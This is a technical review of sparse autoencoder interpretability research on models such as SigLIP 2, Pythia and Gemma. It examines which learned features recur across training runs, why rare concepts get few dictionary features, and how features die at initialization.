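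Wang and colleagues also report that BatchTopK features are sometimes redundant or unclear. For one image, the second and third strongest features had very similar example pictures. For another, the third strongest feature responded to both wheat and bread. On a score of how consistent a feature's images are, BatchTopK averaged 0.12, TopK 0.05 and the sparsemax SAE 0.35. The evidence for redundancy is only a handful of pictures, and the sparsemax SAE's features are sometimes redundant too. For one photograph of a child, its three strongest features were for a baby, a cute girl and a girl playing.

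## The 512 features that carry 99% of activation in SigLIP 2

The BatchTopK experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma mostly measured how well an SAE fits its data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on image-text models and tested whether a second training run finds the same features. On SigLIP 2, the strongest eighth of the features stayed nearly the same across runs, while the rest looked different in every run.

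### Four models and five runs

SigLIP 2 turns a photograph or a caption into a single vector, called an embedding, and is trained to place the embeddings of matching photographs and captions close together. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their SAEs on these embeddings, not on the tokens or patches inside the network, so each feature describes a whole photograph or caption. They passed data from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, through SigLIP 2 and three other models (CLIP, the original SigLIP and AIMv2), and used 600,000 normalised embeddings.

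The first experiment compared several ways of building a dictionary by plotting the R² score against the number of active features. All the SAEs did better than semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs. It also trained more reliably and needed less tuning than most of them.

For the main experiment, they trained five BatchTopK SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different seed. Across the ten pairs of SAEs, stability (the average similarity of matched features) was only 0.16 over the whole dictionary.

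### Separating the top from the tail

A stability score of 0.16 could mean that SAEs find little that is reproducible, or that many barely used features lower the average. Papadimitriou and colleagues ranked the features in each run by mean activation over the dataset and found that the top 512 held about 99% of the total. When they matched only the top 512 from each run, stability rose to 0.92.

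| Group | Features | Share of dictionary | Share of mean activation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 512 | 12.5% | about 99% | 0.92 |
| Tail | 3,584 | 87.5% | about 1% | at most about 0.05 (inferred) |
| All | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 0.16 |

The mean activation of a top feature is about 700 times that of a tail feature, or (0.99/512) / (0.01/3,584). This ratio is sensitive to the rounding in "about 99%". A share of 98.5% would make it about 460, and 99.5% would make it nearly 1,400.

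Papadimitriou and colleagues don't give a separate stability for the tail, but their other two scores limit what it can be. Matching top with top and tail with tail is one of the pairings open to the Hungarian algorithm, so its total can't exceed that of the best pairing for the whole dictionary. If $s$ is the tail's stability, then

$$512 \times 0.92 + 3584\, s \le 4096 \times 0.16$$

which gives $s \le 0.051$. If each pair counted in proportion to its activation instead of equally, the same dictionaries would score roughly 0.99 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.91, instead of 0.16.

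The tail's stability of 0.05 is surprisingly low. The algorithm picks good pairings from thousands of candidates, so even two dictionaries of random directions would score about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.09 in 1,536, the range of embedding sizes in the SigLIP 2 family. One possible explanation is that the dictionary's constraint allows directions shorter than 1, and the stability formula uses dot products, which shrink with length, unlike cosines. The tail's true cosines may therefore be higher than 0.05. But they could reach the top group's 0.92 only if the typical tail direction had a length below 0.25, and then the tail would contribute even less to the reconstruction than its coefficients suggest.

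The top group's 0.92 is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee that every strong feature recurs. At the usual threshold of 0.7, it implies that at least about 73% of the 512 features count as shared. The actual figure is probably a good deal higher, because 73% would require every shared feature to match perfectly.

The cutoff at 512 features depends on the choice of a 99% threshold. A 95% threshold would keep fewer features and a 99.9% threshold would keep more, and the stability would probably change too. The procedure does not require a gap between the 512th and 513th features. A feature that ranks 510th in one run and 515th in another loses its counterpart at the cutoff, which slightly lowers the top group's score. It is safer to think of the features as a gradient from strong and reproducible to weak and unreproducible than as two separate kinds.

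### Changing the mixture of images and text

All five runs used the same data, so their agreement might reflect the statistics of the training set as much as the structure of SigLIP 2. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, from five images per caption to five captions per image. They plotted each dictionary with UMAP, a method for mapping high-dimensional points onto two dimensions that is designed to keep nearby points close.

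When every feature's dot is the same size, the maps change with the training mixture. More text in the training data yields more text features, and more images yield more image features. When the dots are sized by mean activation, the largest ones stay in similar places on all seven maps. The pattern is the same for SigLIP 2, SigLIP and CLIP.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison of seeds because it rests on how the maps look. UMAP distorts distances, and two features in the same region of a map may point in different directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues don't report a score for how well the top features match across mixtures, which could have been compared with the 0.92. Also, even in the most lopsided mixtures, a sixth of the embeddings come from the less common type, which may be enough to learn its most frequent features.

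The ranking also depends on the data mixture, because a feature's mean activation depends on the dataset used to measure it. Suppose a feature fires only on captions, with an average coefficient of 0.06 over all captions. Its mean activation is 0.01 when captions make up a sixth of the data and 0.05 when they make up five sixths.

The test supports the claim that the strong features persist when the proportion of images to captions changes. Papadimitriou and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that these features are "not simply a reflection of the data". Showing that the features also persist when the subject matter changes would require training on a different collection of pictures.

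### Yaks and valentines

Papadimitriou and colleagues also built an interactive tool, VLM-Explore, that shows the photographs or captions on which each feature fires most strongly. They used it to find that many tail features respond to something coherent but rare, such as "yaks" or "valentines day hearts". Features near the top respond to more common things, such as "red" or "two women".

They suggest that this difference explains the instability. A feature for red helps reconstruct many embeddings, so every training run benefits from learning it, while a feature for yaks helps with so few that one run may learn it and another may use that part of its dictionary for something else. They recommend treating features in the tail with caution, because a feature that makes sense in one run may be missing from the next, but they don't dismiss the tail as noise.

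The account fits BatchTopK, whose shared threshold keeps features with a tiny mean activation from firing often. But "rare" here means rare in COCO. On photos of Himalayan livestock, the yak feature might rank near the top and "two women" near the bottom.

It is also unclear how typical these examples are. Papadimitriou and colleagues don't report how many features in the tail are coherent, and they didn't have anyone rate a random sample. They also don't report whether the other four runs have a yak feature that points in a somewhat different direction. If they do, all five runs would have a yak feature, even though the matching score counts those features as different.

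### A share of activation and a share of variance

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the top features as "responsible for nearly all reconstruction", and write in a summary for the Kempner Institute at Harvard that they drive "almost all reconstruction". But they measured these features' share of the coefficients. They don't report a direct test of reconstruction, which would set the 3,584 tail features to zero and calculate R² from the remaining 512.

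The two quantities can differ because explained variance gives more weight to rare, strong features than mean activation does, and because it ignores the average embedding, which can take up a large part of the coefficients. The reconstruction in this paper is a weighted sum of feature directions with no bias vector, so some of the features have to supply the average. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained a different type of SAE on six image-text models, including SigLIP 2. They found a few features with very high squared energy that act much like fixed offsets, one set for images and another for text. Features like these would hold a large share of activation and would almost certainly recur in every run, but much of their contribution would be the same for every image or every caption.

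A rough calculation shows that the tail's share of the variance could be well above its 1% share of activation. If tail features fire with coefficients four times as large as those of top features, they contribute about 4% of the squared energy. Suppose also that the feature directions are at right angles, and that the top features supply the average embedding, which accounts for half of the squared length of a typical embedding. The tail then accounts for about 8% of the variance in the reconstruction. The top 512 features would still account for most of the variance, but "nearly all" would overstate their share.

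The 99% share also doesn't account for the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The standard SAE of Dhimoïla and colleagues reached an R² of 0.884 on SigLIP 2 with a target of 20 active features per embedding. If the SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues fit about as well, they leave around 12% of the variance unexplained, which could easily be more than the tail contributes. Some of what is distinctive about a photograph of a yak may not be captured by any of the SAE's features.

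*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface, defines dominance as a share of squared energy, which is closer to reconstruction error than a share of activation is. Applying this measure to the five SigLIP 2 dictionaries would need no new training and would show whether the same 512 features still rank highest. The measure omits the cross terms between overlapping directions, so it couldn't replace an R² score computed from the top features alone.

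### How much of the tail is in use

The top 512 features in SigLIP 2 carry 99% of activation, whereas Ayonrinde's curve for firing frequencies in GPT-2 would give the top 512 of 4,096 features about 67% of all activations. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 curve uses firing frequencies on text, while the SigLIP 2 figure uses mean activations on captioned photographs. Still, the gap could mean that much of the SigLIP 2 tail is dead or close to it.

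Papadimitriou and colleagues report neither the number of dead features nor the value of $k$ in the five runs, so how often tail features fire can only be estimated. If 20 features are active per embedding, 600,000 embeddings produce 12 million activations. If tail features fire about as strongly as top ones, they account for 1% of these, or 120,000, which is about 33 per tail feature. If half of the tail never fires, each remaining tail feature fires about 67 times. Either number is enough for a person to recognise a subject in the pictures, so the yak and valentine examples are compatible with a tail that is largely dead.

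*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), another SAE study of SigLIP 2, does count dead features. It trained SAEs on image patches from four photograph collections. The number of dead features ranged from 78 on a set of bird pictures to 231 on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. On ImageNet, 600 features, apparently including the dead ones, fired on fewer than one patch in 10 million. On each collection, between 431 and 544 features fired on more than 1% of patches. These counts are close to 512, but that may be a coincidence, since these SAEs describe patches and the counts are based on how often features fire rather than their share of activation.

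On the 600,000 COCO embeddings, a cutoff of one in 10 million would pick out only features that never fire, because a feature that fires even once is well above it. The cutoff of one in a million in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) would do the same. When *Beyond SAEs* calculates how much of a dictionary is in use, it also subtracts near-duplicates, which are groups of features that point in almost the same direction. The top 512 features in SigLIP 2 could contain such groups, in which case they would represent fewer than 512 distinct directions.

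Dead features complicate the interpretation of the 0.16 score. A feature that stops firing early may stay close to its random starting direction, so it would not be expected to match a feature in another run. It lowers the score but is not evidence of whether SAEs learn rare concepts consistently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by reporting some results for live features only and by training its stability predictor on features above a minimum firing rate. Splitting the SigLIP 2 features the same way would separate rare features that each run learns differently from features that no run learned.

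### What a recurring direction shows

Researchers often treat recurrence as a sign that a feature is real, because a direction that independent runs all reach probably reflects something in the network rather than an accident of training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that this reasoning requires the runs to start from different places. They examined a type of SAE with unusually high stability and found that all its runs began with the same dictionary. A shared starting dictionary can't explain the SigLIP 2 result, since runs that began with one would hardly end with an overall score of 0.16.

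Their more relevant objection is that if all the activation vectors share a large average component, directions that stay near the data will look alike whether or not they represent the same thing. When Brzozowski and Chung clustered the activations of the vision model DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to about zero.

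If the top features in SigLIP 2 had a shared component of that size, removing it would lower their cosine from 0.92 to (0.92 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.89. With a baseline of 0.6, the cosine would fall to 0.80. The top features would still be stable, though less so. The tail can't have much of a shared component, because its score is only 0.05.

Even a feature that genuinely recurs may not be meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same leading components every time apart from their sign, yet people often can't describe those components in words. A strong SAE feature might likewise recur simply because the embeddings vary a lot in its direction. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* checks for this by comparing its dominant features with the leading principal components. Papadimitriou and colleagues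 didn't make this comparison for the 512 features, and their evidence that strong features are meaningful comes from looking at examples such as "red".

Features with matching directions can also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on a late layer of the original SigLIP's image encoder, using five SAEs with 6,144 features each and an L1 penalty. It removed a feature, then separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Of 2,560 pairs, 41% passed. The rate was 79% among the 1,338 pairs whose decoder directions and encoder patterns both had cosines above 0.7, so about one in five of these close matches still failed.

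The same experiment supports a link between strength and recurrence without relying on mean activation. Of 640 sampled features, 211 passed in all four other runs. In four of the five SAEs, these features reconstructed more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size.

It was less successful at connecting recurrence with meaning. A feature was named after a COCO object category if objects in that category covered at least half of its activation on two separate sets of images. Only 11 of the 640 SigLIP features got a name. The others could still be meaningful, since COCO's categories are objects such as dogs and buses, and a feature for red would match none of them. The names agreed in all 36 pairs where both features had one, including 12 pairs that failed the ablation test. In this small sample, two features could therefore respond to the same kind of object and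 still affect the network differently.

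## Why rare concepts get so little of the dictionary

The strongest eighth of the features in the SigLIP 2 dictionary accounts for about 99% of its activation, and many of the remaining features respond to rare subjects such as yaks. Training on reconstruction error tends to produce a tail like this because the loss weights a concept by how often it occurs multiplied by how much error a feature for it removes.

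Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and each time it adds a vector of length $c$ at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for that concept, an SAE's average squared error is $pc^2$ higher. If 5% of photographs contain something red and 0.01% contain a yak, with the same $c$, a feature for red removes 500 times as much error as one for yaks. A longer vector can partly make up for rarity. If the yak vector were ten times as long, the ratio would fall to 5.

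The SAE also has fewer examples of rare concepts to learn from. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in about one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens. Between those batches, training on other tokens that activate its feature can shift the feature away from the concept.

A rare concept's low weight is decisive when concepts compete for a limited number of features. If the dictionary had room for every concept, the low weight would matter much less, because even a small reduction in error is worth having.

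### Dividing the dictionary among concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this competition as a budget problem, adapting a model that Ari Brill proposed in 2024 for neural networks in general. They assume that each feature fires for only one concept and that different concepts occupy directions at right angles. The cross terms then vanish, and the average loss is a sum over concepts:

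$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of features it gets, $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on an input where the concept occurs, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. Real features overlap and mix concepts, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, so the model is a simplification.

In the simplest case, every concept is a single direction with a fixed strength. One feature reconstructs a concept completely and a second adds nothing, so the best dictionary of $N$ features gives one to each of the $N$ most common concepts and none to the rest. A larger dictionary adds features for the next most common concepts.

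An SAE can use more than one feature for some concepts, for instance those that occupy a curved or multidimensional region. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to several dozen. Each new feature shortened the arc that the others had to cover. If such a concept is common, it can therefore keep taking up features that might otherwise represent rare concepts.

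To see how far this can go, they assume two power laws. The frequency of the concept ranked $i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on any concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ features. A large $\alpha$ means that rare concepts are much rarer than common ones, and a small $\beta$ means that extra features keep helping for a long time. At the best allocation, one more feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. The reduction for concept $i$ is the slope of its term in the sum:

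$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the exponent $(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ is below 1. The sum of the allocations then grows without limit as more concepts enter, so the share of each common concept shrinks towards zero. The number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

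If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is above 1 and the sum converges. The most common concepts then keep fixed shares of the dictionary however large it gets. The last concept to get a feature has $n_i \approx 1$, so the number of concepts found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, allocations fall as $i^{-1.6}$. The sum of $i^{-1.6}$ over all $i$ is about 2.29, so the most common concept gets 1/2.29, or 44%, of the features, and the top ten get 82%. A dictionary of 10,000 features covers roughly 190 concepts, and one of 100,000 covers roughly 800. These counts depend on exactly where the model sets the cutoff, but their ratio is $10^{1.25/2} = 10^{0.625}$, or about 4.2. About 39,000 of the 90,000 additional features go to the most common concept, which already had the most.

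A single concept that benefits from extra features can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common concept benefited from extra features and every other concept used just one. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

### Which regime real models are in

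Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a collection of published SAEs for Gemma 2, by ranking the features of two SAEs by firing frequency. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 features and −0.57 in the one with 32,000.

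They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each feature corresponds to one concept. That seems to be a mistake. In their own formula, frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so an exponent of −0.74 gives $\alpha = -0.26$, and −0.57 gives −0.43. A negative $\alpha$ is always below $\beta$, which would put these SAEs in the regime where new features mostly capture new concepts.

The corrected reading isn't conclusive, because a concept split across many features would also flatten the curve. If a concept occurs on 10% of tokens and 100 features split those tokens evenly, the ranking shows 100 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, not the concept's true frequency. Michaud and colleagues also inferred $\alpha$ without SAEs, from how fast language models improve with size. Published estimates of that rate give an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues call this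 approach highly speculative.

The estimates of $\beta$ come from artificial data. For points on the surfaces of hollow spheres, the loss in the higher dimensions kept falling up to at least 10,000 features, and $\beta$ was only about 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8. But when the distance from the centre also varied, so that a concept could be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. SAEs with L1 and JumpReLU behaved the same way. Concepts in real models seem to vary in strength, so this is the best evidence that common concepts don't absorb features indefinitely.

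Trained SAEs give mixed evidence that features crowd onto one concept. Features that do so should have near neighbours in the dictionary, with cosine similarities close to 1. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few features have such neighbours. Some of these SAEs have between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, all those neighbours were dead. In an SAE with 7,680 features on Inception v1, a meaningful fraction of features had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

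The concentration in SigLIP 2 also looks unlike the crowded regime. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the most common concept accounts for 61% of all concept occurrences, but these are spread over 44% of the dictionary. If one feature fired per occurrence, with equal coefficients, the top eighth of the features would carry only about 17% of activation. Crowding spreads activation more evenly across features, so an extremely steep curve suggests unequal concepts or dead features instead.

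### A benchmark with known concepts

Nobody can check which concepts an SAE has missed in a real model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. The directions' frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 0.5, scaled to run from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%. The most common directions have an average coefficient of 5 when active, and the rarest have an average of 4. The most common direction therefore matters about 1,250 times as much as the rarest by the rule of frequency times squared length, mainly because it is active 800 times as often.

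The directions also depend on one another in ways that resemble real concepts. Two thirds of them belong to 128 trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Only one child of a parent can be active at a time. Weak random correlations link the rest of the structure. On average, 34 directions are active per input.

Every SAE in the main comparison trained on 200 million inputs and had 4,096 features, enough to represent at most a quarter of the directions separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately because they believe that SAEs for language models are also always too small. They matched each feature with its closest true direction and used an F1 score to measure how well the feature's firing predicted that direction's activity. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of the direction's occurrences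 on which the feature fires, and a perfect score is 1.

The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. It trains the first 128 features, the first 512, the first 2,048 and the whole dictionary each to reconstruct the input on its own, which pushes general concepts into the first features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored lower, and almost the same as each other, at 20 and 25 active features. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent directions averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect those directions was available.

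Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages over features and do not compare frequent with rare directions. These averages don't measure how well SAEs recover rare directions, because they include only directions that were some feature's best match. The 12,000 or more directions without a feature don't lower the score, so an SAE that perfectly learned only the most common quarter of directions would score 1. The same SAEs could be used to measure recovery as a function of frequency, which would test the allocation model's prediction that SAEs assign features to the most frequent directions first.

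Every direction in the benchmark is a single line, so there is nothing for extra features to cover. The simple version of the model therefore predicts 4,096 clean features, one for each of the 4,096 most common directions, but the trained SAEs fall short of that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute much of the gap to mixed features, which can result from too small a dictionary as well as from too small a $k$. A rare concept can thus contribute to a mixed feature without having a feature of its own. Stronger correlations raised the variance explained by most designs but slightly lowered F1.

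Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit what the earlier choices left over, reconstructed the data best but recovered the directions poorly. With only 15 active features per input, more of BatchTopK's features counted as dead, despite the auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These features still fired occasionally, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

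### How features die before training starts

Dead features leave fewer features to represent any concept. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many networks and found that almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. They attribute the difference to the average activation vector $\mu$.

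Before training, the biases are zero and a feature's encoder pattern $w$ is a random direction. Its score on an input $x$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on content. If $\mu$ is very long, a feature that points away from it has a negative score on every input and never fires, while a feature that points towards it always fires.

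Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector. Across random features, the fixed part of the score is roughly normally distributed with a spread proportional to $\|\mu\|$, while a feature's varying part has a spread proportional to $\|\sigma\|$. Over 100,000 inputs, the largest value of the varying part is about $C = 4.26$ of its own standard deviations. A feature whose fixed part lies further below zero than that cannot recover on any input, and the fraction of such features is

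$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Under TopK, a feature must also beat its competitors. If the $k$ winners out of $n$ features are nearly the same on every input, the fraction that never wins is approximately

$$P = \Phi(t_k - C/\gamma), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Average vector's share of squared length | Features that never score above zero | Features that never reach the top 64 |
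|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 98% | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 39% | 98% |

This mechanism matters only when the average dominates the activations. At $\gamma = 1$, where the average makes up half of their squared length, only about one feature in 100,000 never scores above zero. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1, so the mechanism can't explain its long tail. It could explain a largely dead tail in SigLIP 2 only if the average embedding there is far more dominant than at $\gamma = 1$.

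Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genetic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 when counting features whose scores never rise above zero, and 0.89 when counting features that never reach the top $k$. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with 98% of its features dead, as the formula predicts.

The formula is less accurate in some layers of the protein model ESM3 because it assumes normally distributed scores. In layer 29, the largest value of the varying part is typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some features that the formula predicts are dead occasionally fire. The TopK version also requires $\gamma$ to be above about 3, because at lower values the selected features change from input to input. Neither version accounts for other causes of death. In Evo1, a genetic model, four directions hold 99% of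 the variance, and features that don't point along them are never selected. Even with the average removed, 73% of its features were dead at the start of training and about 58% were dead at the end. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction solved that problem. Large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill features that started out alive.

Training can revive dead features, but slowly when $\gamma$ is high. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, features that were dead only because TopK selected others with higher scores became active again within about 200,000 steps, as the selected features' scores shrank. Features whose scores were always negative did not revive until the bias learned the average vector. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the dictionary was still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss couldn't revive features with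 negative scores because it also excludes them.

Starting the bias at the average of the activations avoids the wait, and it can help more than enlarging the dictionary. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in SAEs trained on ESM3. An SAE with 2,048 features and the corrected bias covered 100 concepts, while one with 8,192 features and no correction covered 73. Death at initialization shrinks the working dictionary, and under the allocation model the rarest concepts would be the first to drop out of it, even though which features die is unrelated to how rare a concept is.

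### Changing the data or the loss

Anthropic researchers who trained SAEs on one of their Claude models found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller things such as coffee shops or street intersections. They suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture rare concepts without needing so many features. Their Specialized SAEs start from a general SAE and continue training on text about one subject. In the allocation model, this raises $p_i$ for that subject's concepts without changing $N$.

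To adapt an SAE to one subject, researchers started with a small sample of text about it and retrieved similar passages from a general collection. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then trained an existing 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B on that text. With the same number of active features, its reconstructions of physics text preserved the model's predictions better than those of an SAE trained further on general text. Its features also covered more of the rare words in physics papers, meaning that more of those words were among the ten next tokens that some feature promoted most strongly. Retrieving passages by meaning worked better than retrieving them by keywords.

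Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss combines inputs. The tilted loss replaces the average over a batch of $m$ inputs with

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,t\,\ell_j}\Big)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary loss on input $j$ and $t$ sets the tilt. If four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 at $t = 1$ and approaches 5, the largest of the four, as $t$ grows. Training then concentrates on the inputs that the SAE handles worst.

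On a tiny language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 64 features and an extreme tilt had a slightly higher average error but a lower error on rare tokens. On physics text, a language model using written descriptions of the features was better at predicting when they fired if the SAE had been trained with the tilt. Without the tilt, the specialized features reconstructed the text better than the general ones but were no easier to describe. Because the tilt responds to large errors, whether or not the input is rare, some features could end up representing inputs that are merely noisy.

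The most prominent result comes from a test on short biographies. A classifier built on Pythia-70M was trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the features most responsible for that reliance, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst.

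| SAE used to remove gender | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. Specialization added 12.5 points at first, but only half a point after the classifier was retrained. The gain was larger, and lasted through retraining, when the dictionaries had first been cut from 32,768 features to 4,096. But that comparison favours the specialized SAE, because it could adjust to the cut during extra training that the general one apparently didn't get. Gender is also a common concept in text, so the test shows that a specialized SAE can separate concepts more cleanly in its own subject, but is little evidence about whether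 it can find rare ones.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adapts existing SAEs to new subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains SAEs on medical text and reports features that are more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope. Because its SAEs leave little variance unexplained, it also concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. But a symptom that appears in one medical token out of a million contributes about a millionth of the variance if its vector is of ordinary length, so an SAE could miss thousands of such concepts and still explain almost as much variance.

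## Which features recur across training runs of Pythia, Llama and DINOv2

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On a small language model, fewer than half of one run's features had a close counterpart in a second run. In the allocation model, two runs would learn the same concepts even if the dictionary had room for only some of them, because every run benefits most from learning the most common ones.

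### Nine runs on one layer of Pythia

The SAEs reconstructed the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Each TopK SAE had 32,768 features and trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data. Both runs used the same tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights could make the dictionaries differ.

Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder matches agreed, and 42% of features met this rule. They then trained seven more SAEs and counted the features in each run that had no counterpart in any other run. The share without a counterpart fell from 58% when each run was compared with one other to about 35% when it was compared with eight.

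About 35% of the features recur in none of the eight other runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, independently of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The 65% that do recur appear in about two thirds of the other runs on average ($0.42/0.65$).

Pooling runs is a slow way to build a complete list of features. In each run, 35% of the features, or about 11,500, are missing from the other eight. Over the nine runs, that makes about 103,000 features, three times the size of any one dictionary. This share falls slowly as runs are added. A curve that levels off above zero fits the decline much better than one that continues to zero, though nine runs are a small basis for predicting what would happen with a hundred.

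### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, and two runs shared only 30% of their features. The size of the dictionary might explain the drop, since larger dictionaries on Pythia also had lower sharing rates. The ratio of features to numbers in the activation vector doesn't explain it, because that ratio was the same for the smaller models.

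On Pythia, raising $k$ lowered the sharing rate, and training for longer raised it. The effect of training time is evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of the disagreement between runs. Absorption usually gets worse with longer training, so if it were the main cause, the runs should have agreed less. The sharing rate was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

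On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier researchers had reported over 90% sharing on GPT-2, but with an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence in general to the many local minima of the training loss where training can settle. The L1 penalty may remove some of these minima, such as those in which large coefficients mostly cancel. Like TopK, BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so its features may depend on the seed about as much, but this comparison did not include it.

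### Firing frequency is an imperfect guide

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature in one run fired over 10 million tokens to see whether common features are the ones that recur. The features that fired most often were shared with all eight other runs, and those that fired least often were shared with none. Between these extremes, however, a significant number of unshared features fired more often than the average fully shared feature, and firing frequency seemed to fall as the average similarity to the matched features rose.

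A frequency cutoff would therefore classify very frequent and very rare features correctly but misclassify many in between. This is consistent with the SigLIP 2 result, where the strongest 512 features were nearly the same in every run, because Papadimitriou and colleagues ranked features by mean activation. Under TopK, a feature that fires often with tiny coefficients ranks high by frequency and low by mean activation. BatchTopK's shared threshold rules out such features, so frequency might be a better guide for BatchTopK models.

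### Unshared features with clear descriptions

An unshared feature could be a training accident with no clear meaning, or a meaningful feature that the other runs missed. To find out which, Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every feature in two of the dictionaries, then tested the descriptions with detection scoring.

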